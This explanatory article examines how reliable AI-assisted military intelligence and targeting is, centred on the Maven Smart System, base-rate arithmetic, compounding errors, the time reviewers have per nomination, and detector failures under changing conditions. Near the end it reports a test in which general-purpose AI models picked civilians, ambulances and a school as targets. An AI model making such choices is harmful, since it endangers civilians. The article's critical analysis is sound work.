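# Reliability of machine-learning intelligence analysis and automated course-of-action generation at volumes humans cannot review

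## From collected intelligence to a proposed plan

Military intelligence analysis turns information collected about an opponent into judgements that a commander can act on. Analysts used to study photographs by hand, linguists listened to intercepted calls, and a staff combined the results and wrote plans. Over the past decade, armed forces have given parts of this work to machine learning, software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This software now marks vehicles in satellite pictures, plots reports from many sources on one map and suggests how to respond. It works too fast for people to review most of what it handles. The reliability of its output depends on each step between sensor and plan, because an error at one step is passed on to the next.

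Intelligence staffs sort their material by how it is collected. Imagery intelligence, such as a satellite picture of a truck park, comes from cameras and imaging radar. US agencies treat it as part of geospatial intelligence. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted transmissions, such as a radio call between two drivers. Human intelligence comes from people, such as a villager who reports that a convoy passed in the night. Measurement and signature intelligence comes from physical traces, such as the heat of an engine. Open-source intelligence comes from material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as a photograph on social media. Multi-source intelligence, or multi-INT, combines several of these types, which is useful because their weaknesses differ. A picture shows a vehicle's shape but not who is using it, while an intercept may reveal the user but only a rough location.

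### One vehicle, from image to plan

One evening in the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images in a command post in North Carolina while an AI program scanned the same images for targets. The program picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes this account from Bloomberg.

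The full path has more stages. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the same corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed the ones that its exercises rehearse, from finding possible targets to firing on them. With collection and fusion added, the tank's route looks like this:

1. At collection, an officer who manages the sensors asks for a pass over the area, and a satellite takes the picture.
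2. At detection, a computer-vision model (software trained on labelled images) draws a box around part of the picture and attaches a label, "tank", with a confidence score.
3. At fusion, software or an analyst combines the box with other reports, such as an intercept or a radar track, into one estimate of what the object is, where it is and what it is doing.
4. At nomination, the system proposes the object to a person as a possible target. Nobody has approved anything yet.
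5. At validation, an analyst accepts or rejects the identification. Targeting staff, with legal advice, then decide whether the object is a lawful target and how urgent it is.
6. At course-of-action development, software or staff propose what to do about it and with which weapon.
7. At decision, a commander approves or refuses. If the answer is yes, a unit fires, and analysts examine the damage afterwards.

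An early mistake can gain credibility in later stages. Suppose the model labels a fuel lorry as a missile launcher, and fusion then links an intercepted call from a nearby unit to the same location. The analyst who validates the result sees a launcher apparently supported by two sources.

### Mission analysis and courses of action

Matching one launcher to one tank is about the smallest possible course of action (COA). Headquarters also write COAs for brigades and whole campaigns. At those levels, a COA is a candidate plan that states who does what, when, where and with which means to accomplish a mission. Under US Army doctrine, the staff starts with mission analysis. For example, if a brigade is ordered to stop enemy armour from crossing a river before Thursday, its staff identifies the tasks stated in the order (hold two bridges) and the tasks it implies (find out whether the river has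 a ford). The staff also lists the limits, such as a hospital that nobody may fire near, the troops and fuel available, the assumptions it has to make and the risks. It then restates the mission and bases all later planning on that restatement.

In course-of-action (COA) development, the staff drafts a few options and checks them against doctrine's criteria: each must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and different from the others in more than detail. The staff then tests the options against the enemy's likely responses and compares them, and the commander chooses one. A COA is viable if the unit could carry it out with the forces, time, fuel and weapons it has, under the rules it has been given. Software that generates options works from the problem statement as given, so if a hospital is left out during mission analysis, a plan that shells it may look sound three steps later.

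Officials use "course of action" for both narrow and broad plans. When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told an audience in March 2026 that one system now goes from identifying a target to a course of action, he seems to have meant matching weapons to targets. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Maven programme, used the term more broadly when he described language models that help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Both remarks appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

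In either case a person formally makes the decision, and software that only informs or recommends it is a decision-support system. Probasco put the Maven Smart System in that class. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The usual example is Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area and dives on radars whose emissions it detects. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The distinction is real, but it depends only on who decides, regardless of how closely that person looked. The same detection model could serve either kind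 of system.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over the leading role. The name now covers more than one product, which causes some confusion in the figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's (NGA) product, NGA Maven, analyses imagery. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains that the Maven Smart System (MSS) is Palantir's platform for intelligence of all kinds, including the imagery detections.

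The platform's feeds include drone video, satellite images, ground radar, signals intelligence, documents, readiness reports from friendly units, supply records and social media posts. Before such a platform existed, analysts collected these from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer in 2026 that his people had spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are his recollection, not the result of a time study, but they explain why the military badly wanted all the data on a single screen.

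The screen shows a map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, compared it to Google Earth for war, with white dots that give each object's coordinates, elevation and whether it is friend or foe. Yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). A function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon and munition for each target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks a detected target, compares the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. Each yellow box is still a statistical guess, and Probasco recounted that soldiers saw the algorithms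 do worse as the weather changed.

Palantir later connected language models to MSS through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, which drew on unpublished company documents, Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets staff without programming skills build functions on top of a language model. Batir told Manson that such models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an outside system's drone detections went into MSS, and an assistant then produced recommendations from them. Any errors the detection model made would therefore become part of the evidence the assistant used. The language models have so far come from Anthropic, whose Claude has run on classified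 networks, but the company and the Pentagon are now in open dispute.

The number of users has grown quickly. In May 2025 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, a figure that later accounts, including CSIS's, attributed to MSS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of people using "Maven" at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 in September. The growth followed the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary had ordered that MSS become a program of record, with its own stable place in the budget, by the end of September.

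The Marine Corps opened the Maven Smart System (MSS) to personnel at every echelon of its listed commands on October 1, 2026. Its instructions cover every network a person may use, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The earlier licence covered only particular units on the secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines had used MSS in the month before an August training summit, and the service has also replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Stanley told a conference in September that MSS was spreading into logistics, readiness and budget data and had already displaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

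Allies are also adopting Maven. NATO's version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026, with accreditation for its classified network, and it accepts models from several suppliers, including France's Mistral, according to an announcement published in August (NATO, 2026). Ukraine uses Maven to combine data from thousands of sensors against Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. Poland has since signed its own contract, as Adamowski (2026) reported on November 30 in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the contract's value at $300 million.

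### What the volume figures count

The case for this software rests on figures that measure different things. Some count raw material, while others count detections, nominations or strikes, and press accounts use them interchangeably. Several of the figures come from Manson, who discussed them with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* and in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

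| Figure | Who stated it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 85 years for one analyst to review one day of Maxar's satellite imagery | Maxar's chief technology officer, to CSIS, 2022 | Images, before any detection |
| 179 data sources in 2024 | Manson, on US Central Command, cited by CSIS | Feeds |
| About 20 people matching a cell of over 2,000 | Probasco, from research with the 18th Airborne Corps | Staff, in exercises |
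| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, cited by Probasco | Targets chosen or dismissed; a goal |
| From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Manson, in GZERO Media | Targets the system can "process" |
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran | US Central Command, cited by Manson to Hendrix | Strikes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days against Iran | Stanley, quoted by Harper | Strikes |

Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look at a day's pictures from its satellites as they were in 2022, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. The estimate assumes that somebody has to look at everything, including the open ocean, and Maxar is in the imagery business, but even a tenth of that number would be unattainable. Supply has grown since then. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has added more than 200 of them over the last several years.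 NRO (2026) described the growth as more than human operators can manage, though it was referring to running the satellites, not reading their pictures. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth said that "millions" of detections arrive at his agency each day. Terrill reported that, according to defense officials, about 6 million pages of text go through Maven each day.

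The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 needs more care. The larger group was the targeting cell in combat during the 2003 Iraq war, while the smaller one worked in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped build the software. Probasco did not give the number of wrong targets for either cell. Whitworth repeated the claim in 2025 and added that the newer team had outperformed the older one.

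A thousand decisions an hour would allow 3.6 seconds for each, or 72 seconds of one person's time if all twenty people shared the work and did nothing else. Probasco and Whitworth both described this as a rate the Army hoped to reach. By March 2026, Tom's Hardware was describing it as a rate at which Maven can generate recommendations, which is a different quantity because software can issue a recommendation that nobody reads.

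The strike figures come from the military. Manson cautioned that a thousand strikes in a day need not be due to AI. When she spoke in April, Central Command had acknowledged using AI tools but had not named MSS, which she had identified through her own reporting. Stanley openly credited Maven in September. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells the software, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the work for twice as many in two weeks. If his figures are right, the number of targets one person can plan in a week has grown more than a thousandfold.

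The rise to 5,000 a day is the least certain claim. CSIS cited an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who attributed a fivefold gain in targeting speed to language models. GZERO Media wrote of targets that the system could process. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a second-hand summary of an extract from the book, refers to targets hit. That does not fit the Iran campaign, where 13,000 strikes in 38 days averaged about 340 a day; at 5,000 a day, the total would have been 190,000. The figure more plausibly describes a capacity to produce nominations. None of these accounts gives the number of nominations behind the 13,000 strikes, which would show how much checking people had to do.

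### Measures of correctness

Speed and volume leave open how often the output is right. CSIS wrote that MSS can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, and offered no error rates in support. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify is eroding, on the strength of interviews. Settling such a disagreement takes counts of correct and incorrect outputs. Here is an invented example, in which software examines 10,000 objects and 100 of them are missile launchers:

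| | Launcher | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers, and flags 90 of the launchers and 99 of the other objects. Recall, the share of the items sought that the software finds, is 90 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of irrelevant items that it wrongly flags, is 1 percent. The base rate, the share of all items examined that are the kind sought, is also 1 percent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 of 189, or about 48 percent, so more than half of the flags are wrong. Where launchers are rarer, precision is lower even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Accuracy, the share of all objects sorted correctly, is misleading here because a program that never flagged anything would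 score 99 percent.

A system is well calibrated if the confidence score it attaches to each flag matches how often it is right, so that flags scored at 90 percent are correct 90 percent of the time. If the software in the example had given each of its 189 flags a score of 90 percent, about 170 should have been launchers. Only 90 were, so an analyst who relied on the score would have trusted the system far too much.

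## How volume turns small error rates into many errors

In the launcher example, one object in a hundred was a launcher. A wider search, such as every vehicle in a province, would include far more objects that nobody is looking for. Suppose software examines 1,000,000 items in a day and 1,000 of them are real targets, a base rate of 0.1 percent. With the same 90 percent recall and 1 percent false-positive rate, the software finds 900 of the targets but also flags 1 percent of the other 999,000 items, which adds 9,990 false flags. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 percent, so there are about eleven false flags for every correct one.

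With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The top line is the share of all items that the software flags correctly, and f × (1 − b) is the share it flags wrongly. When targets are rare, better recall hardly helps, because there are so few targets left to find. Perfect recall would raise precision in this example only from 8.3 to 9.1 percent. A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal:

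| False-positive rate (illustrative) | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Reaching 90 percent precision therefore takes a false-positive rate a hundred times lower than the one in the example. That can be hard to achieve, as experience in computer security shows, where detectors also search huge volumes of data for rare events. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that programs for detecting network intrusions would overwhelm their users with false alarms unless their false-positive rates were very low. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors still had rates of around one in a hundred, and that only a rare exception reached one in a thousand. Those rates do not apply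 directly to spotting tanks, but they are a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that a tank detector achieves one in ten thousand.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives an example from breast screening. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of those who test positive once have cancer. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes counting cases instead of using percentages as a known remedy. A commander who hears "900 right and 9,990 wrong" is less likely to be misled than one who hears "90 percent recall".

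### Errors along the chain

Flags from a detector pass through several more stages before anyone acts on them. Suppose there are five stages, each is right 98 percent of the time, and a mistake at one stage doesn't affect the chance of mistakes at the others. All five stages would then be right for about 90 percent of items (0.98^5), and about one item in ten would come out wrong.

Real stages are not independent, because they share inputs and conditions. Fog that blurs a picture for the detection model also blurs it for the analyst who validates the result. This overlap can increase the share of items that every stage gets right. If all five stages fail on the same 2 percent of items, such as vehicles half hidden by trees, the other 98 percent are processed correctly. If each stage fails on different items, the failures add up to 10 percent. Independence is therefore close to the worst case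 when every stage has to be right, provided that each stage is 98 percent accurate in the field and not just on clean test data.

A chain can have a high average accuracy and still do very badly on some days. If no stage errs on four clear days and each stage is right 90 percent of the time on a fifth, foggy day, each stage averages 98 percent over the five days. The chain as a whole averages about 92 percent, slightly better than in the independent case, but all the errors fall on the foggy day, when 41 percent of the output is wrong.

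Shared weaknesses do the most damage where one stage is supposed to check another. Suppose two checks each let through 10 percent of the 9,990 false flags. About 100 false flags survive both checks if the checks fail independently, but 999 survive if both miss the same ones. An inflatable tank could fool a model and then an analyst looking at the same picture, so a second look is less useful than a report from a different kind of sensor.

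### Time to check each nomination

GZERO Media reported that Maven had a capacity of 5,000 nominations a day. Suppose 20 reviewers share that load and each works eight hours without a break. They would have about 115 seconds for each nomination, and at 99 percent precision, 50 nominations would be wrong every day. With 1,000 nominations a day, the same team would have nearly ten minutes for each, and ten would be wrong at the same precision.

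If the error rate and total review time stay the same, a fivefold increase in volume produces five times as many errors and leaves a fifth of the time to catch each one. If hurried reviewers catch a smaller share, the errors they miss grow faster than the volume does. Suppose a slow day produces 10 wrong nominations and a fast day produces 50, and reviewers catch eight in ten at the slower pace but only half at the faster one. Then 2 wrong nominations get past reviewers on the slow day and 25 on the fast day. Finding the actual catch rates requires experiments.

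Two minutes may be enough to see that a lorry is not a tank, but hardly enough to pull up last week's imagery, telephone another unit and find out who uses a building. If a proper check took ten minutes, 20 people could finish 960 in a day, and all 5,000 would need more than 100 people. Short checks are also better suited to catching obvious failures, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that AI errors are often plausible falsehoods.

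Accounts from users suggest that some checks are even shorter. Manson told GZERO Media about an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The Conversation reported that an Israeli source had told the magazine +972 he would spend 20 seconds on a target in Gaza. It also cited an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the legal definitions. At 20 seconds per target, the hypothetical team of 20 could process 28,800 nominations a day and accurately report that a person had looked at each one.

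### Working back from tolerated harm

A force can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the number of serious errors it is prepared to tolerate. Call that number T, and let N be the number of nominations in the same period. Let s be the share of wrong nominations that get past review and lead to action, and h the share of those actions that cause serious harm. If p is precision, the expected number of serious errors is N × (1 − p) × s × h. Keeping it at or below T requires:

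p ≥ 1 − T / (N × s × h)

Suppose a force will tolerate one serious error in a 30-day month, and its software makes 5,000 nominations a day, or 150,000 in the month. Suppose also that one wrong nomination in ten gets past review and one in ten of the resulting actions causes serious harm. The force can then tolerate 100 wrong nominations in the month, which requires 99.93 percent precision. At 99 percent precision, the software would make 1,500 wrong nominations, leading to 15 serious errors. If the reviewers caught nothing, the required precision would rise to 99.993 percent.

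With the base rate of 0.1 percent and recall of 90 percent used earlier, 99.93 percent precision means about one false flag per 1.7 million irrelevant items. No detector is likely to manage that on its own, so the requirement has to apply to the whole chain, and other sensors and checks would have to remove most of the false flags before they became nominations. If the chain cannot meet the requirement, the force can reduce the number of nominations. At 99 percent precision, with the same assumptions about review and harm, a limit of one serious error a month allows about 333 nominations a day.

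The formula gives an average. Even if errors occurred independently, a force that averaged one serious error a month would have three or more in about one month in twelve, and fog or a new type of decoy would cluster them further. Commanders, lawyers and governments have to choose T, because it depends on how much harm to accept and for what military gain. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes them state that choice.

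### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

So far, all serious errors have been counted together against a single tolerated number. Accuracy is misleading when targets are rare, as in the launcher example, and combining precision and recall into one score does not solve the problem, because the usual combination, the F1 score, gives both the same weight. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, points out that on most real missions commanders would prefer one of two models with the same score over the other.

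The errors in a chain that runs from images to plans differ too much in their costs for any average to be safe:

| Error | Invented example | Likely cost | What a requirement could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A reviewer rejects a lorry flagged as a launcher | Staff time, perhaps a wasted drone flight | False flags per reviewer per day |
| Miss | The software passes over a real launcher | The launcher fires | Share of launchers missed, by weather and terrain |
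| Misidentified civilian site | The software labels a clinic a command post | Civilian deaths | Number of protected sites nominated |
| Unworkable plan | A column runs out of fuel before the river | A failed mission, friendly losses | Share of plans that are not viable |

Two systems that each make 100 errors on 10,000 objects are both 99 percent accurate, but their errors can have very different consequences. One system's errors might all just waste an analyst's time, while the other's might include 90 of that kind and ten that nominate clinics as targets.

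Reducing one kind of error usually increases another. If a developer lowers the confidence score at which the software raises a flag, the software will miss fewer launchers but flag more lorries by mistake. The right setting depends on the place as well as the target. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reported an argument she had heard for accepting more error at sea than in a city. The argument was that if merchant ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, most of what remains there is hostile and few civilians are at risk.

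The base-rate formula supports part of that argument. If half the vessels in the zone were hostile, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would have a precision of 99 percent, compared with 8 percent in the search of a million items. The argument depends on whether the merchant ships have left, and Manson added that a force must still take care not to hit its own vessels. A requirement therefore has to state the conditions in which it applies and set a separate limit for each kind of error.

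### Would people alone do better?

Supporters of the software can fairly reply that people working without it also make mistakes and miss a great deal. According to CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, so recall on that footage was zero. Manson described a team of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson).

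Nordot, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, said soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven closer to 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. People were more accurate on a single picture, though still wrong about one time in six, but software can find more tanks when there are too many pictures for people to review. Suppose a million pictures contain 1,000 tanks and staff have time to check a random 5 percent of the pictures. At 84 percent they find 42 tanks, while software that searches everything at 60 percent finds 600. This comparison omits how many false tanks the software would report alongside the 600, which cannot be calculated from the percentages in the summary.

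A 2019 case shows that detecting more targets does not necessarily reduce harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in the later judgement of who was in it and what they were doing. A test of vehicle detection would not record that mistake.

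Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a version of the investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, also looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. He found no evidence that it had reduced harm there, and civilian deaths rose. But Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes in its summary of the findings that policy changes contributed to the rise. The number of strikes that Maven aided is also classified. The Somali record therefore weakens confident claims that the software made strikes safer, but it cannot show that the software made them more dangerous.

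A controlled comparison could settle more. Organisers would place known military and civilian objects in an exercise area, give several teams the same sensor data, and randomly assign each team to work with or without the software for the same number of hours. The data would have to include everything the sensors collected, so that objects in pictures an unaided team never reached would count as misses. Assessors would then count each kind of error separately, without knowing which team had produced which result.

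Anyone comparing machine errors with human errors would need totals as well as rates. A team that halves its error rate while handling five times as many targets still makes two and a half times as many errors. They would also need to choose the human baseline carefully. The Department of Defense advises against loose requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they don't specify whether the standard is the best person or the average one, or whether that person is at peak or typical performance.

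### Published requirements

No numerical limit on errors for Maven or a comparable system appears to be public. The Department of Defense guidebook explains how to choose measures when assessing models and writing requirements, but those passages set no thresholds. It also says that, as of February 2025, the armed services had published no procedures or standards for accrediting machine-learning models. Accreditation is the step at which an official accepts a model for a particular use.

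The closest thing Maven has to a public target is one for speed, the Army's hope of making a thousand decisions an hour. Probasco found that the contract let the 18th Airborne Corps set goals for each 90-day development cycle instead of fixed requirements, and that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project there, judged progress by targeting efficiency. This is a sensible way to develop software quickly, but outsiders can't tell from it what error rate would have led the Army to hold the system back. Classified documents may specify one.

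Press reports describe an error rate that the Israeli military accepted in practice. Its Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 on how closely they matched the traits of known militants. According to sources cited by Ynetnews, the military approved extensive use of the system after intelligence officers checked a random sample and put its accuracy at 90 percent. Fortune (2024) reported that the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point, but noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their account. If "accuracy" meant the share of listed people who were correctly identified, about 3,700 people on a list of that size were there by mistake. If it meant the share of all Gazans whom the system sorted correctly, the number could have been far higher, because most people in Gaza were not militants.

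## Detecting and identifying objects

A detection model turns a picture into a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. Designs differ, but most detectors go through roughly the same steps:

1. Input: the software cuts a large satellite picture into tiles, because models work on pictures of limited size. Drone video arrives as a series of frames. A detector for radio signals can work on a spectrogram, a picture that plots frequency against time, in which a transmission appears as a bright patch.
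2. Candidate regions: the model marks areas that may contain an object. It usually draws several overlapping boxes around the same vehicle, and a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score. In a tightly parked column, this step can delete the box around a second, real vehicle.
3. Labels and scores: for each box, the model computes a score for every class it knows, such as tank, lorry or launcher.
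4. Threshold: the software discards every box whose best score falls below a chosen number.
5. Tracking: in video, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path.

Testers must decide how closely a model's box has to fit an object to count as correct. Under one common rule, the overlap between the model's box and a hand-drawn box must be at least half the total area the two boxes cover. For a vehicle 10 pixels square, a box of the same size placed 3 pixels too far to the right passes (70 pixels of overlap out of 130), while one placed 4 pixels too far fails (60 out of 140). Two teams that use different rules can therefore report different accuracy figures for the same model.

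Tracking can correct some of a detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector finds a moving lorry in 60 percent of frames and wrongly flags a patch of glare in 10 percent. If the tracker reports only what appears in at least three frames out of five, and the frames are independent, it reports the lorry 68 percent of the time and the glare less than 1 percent. The benefit disappears when the same cause produces the error in every frame, since a rock that looks like a building will look like one in all five. Trackers also add errors. If two lorries pass each other under a bridge, the software may swap them and attach what an analyst knew about the first lorry to the second.

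### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a model scores ten vehicles on how strongly each resembles a missile launcher. Five are launchers, with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.35. The other five are lorries, with scores of 0.82, 0.66, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.15.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Lorries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
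| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

One lorry scores higher than three of the launchers, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, the force needs a better model or more evidence, such as a second picture from another angle. The task is also harder in practice than in this example, because real launchers are much rarer than lorries.

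A threshold suits only the conditions under which it was chosen. If snow lowers every launcher's score by 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds two launchers instead of four. An analyst would have no obvious way to notice, because no box appears on the screen around a missed launcher.

### Vehicle, type and owner

Detecting a vehicle takes less detail than naming its type. In a satellite picture where each pixel covers half a metre, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide takes up about 14 by 7 pixels. That is enough to tell it from a bush and perhaps from a car, but two models of tank may differ by only a few pixels. In the 1950s John Johnson, a US Army scientist, found that human observers needed about four times as much detail to recognise the class of a target as to notice it, and about six times as much to identify the type.

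Better images do not by themselves show which side a vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so even after correctly identifying one, analysts have to work out whose it is from markings, position, movement or intercepted calls. It is even harder to tell whether the people in an ordinary car are fighters, since the car looks the same either way.

Near Barisha in 2019, Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed, but the detection did not show who was in it. Shabibi wrote that most American surveillance was pointed at Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres from the car in which Barakat and his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving home. A vehicle moving so close to the raid could have been carrying Islamic State fighters or belonged to somebody who lived nearby, and the label "vehicle" would have been correct either way. Maven's part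 in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, and the published accounts do not establish what else the commander who called in the attack knew.

The same ability can help prevent a strike. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the forces tested Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Detection alone is useful in such a case because any unexpected person is a reason to hold fire, whereas a decision to attack someone depends on who that person is.

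In simulations, general-purpose AI models have done badly at telling civilians from fighters. In 2026 Vals AI, an AI evaluation company, gave models from eight companies hypothetical targeting tasks. Many of the models chose civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели*. One task used 2025 satellite pictures that included a school in Minab, Iran, where a real strike killed more than 100 children on the first day of the American campaign. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school as a target in 70 percent of cases, according to Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*.

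Anthropic replied that the examples clearly broke its rules, that it blocks users when it notices such behaviour, and that the test involved image recognition, not a real operation. The results do not measure Maven's performance, because its detectors are separate computer-vision models. CSIS notes that developers often train such models for one specific task.

### When conditions change

A model learns which pixel patterns went with which labels in its training images, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it encounters in use. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven's training data was skewed towards desert scenes, and the system's success rate dropped in other surroundings.

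*Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The early algorithms were erratic even in dry country. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

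Weather has a similar effect. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognise objects in Ukrainian snow, and that a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera. The algorithms also could not recognise tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage.

A satellite mostly photographs the roofs of vehicles, while a low-flying drone also films their sides and wheels, so a model trained on one view may fail on the other. An enemy can also deliberately make the images differ from the training data, by using netting to break up a launcher's outline or an inflatable decoy to imitate a launcher.

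A model can keep giving high confidence scores when this happens. In many designs, the last step converts raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes the model knows. If z is the raw score for a class, the formula is:

confidence in a class = e^z for that class / sum of e^z over all classes

Suppose a model can label objects only as launchers, lorries or tanks, and it gives a combine harvester raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 for those classes. The formula turns these scores into 95 percent confidence that the harvester is a launcher. This means only that the harvester resembles a launcher more than it resembles a lorry or a tank. Some detectors have a "background" class or score each class separately, but these scores also depend on the training pictures, so an unfamiliar object can still score high unless a separate check makes the software withhold a label. Calibrating the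 model beforehand does not prevent this, because the calibration holds only for data similar to the data used to calibrate it.

Retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy, given time and pictures of the new conditions. In Ukraine, Manson said, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They began to recover after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain their algorithms. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on them.

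The delay matters most at the start of a war, when commanders badly want speed and the models have seen little of the enemy's equipment in that setting. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, with a war over Taiwan in mind. They have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson had learned of many problems, and said that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want.

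### Maven's reported accuracy

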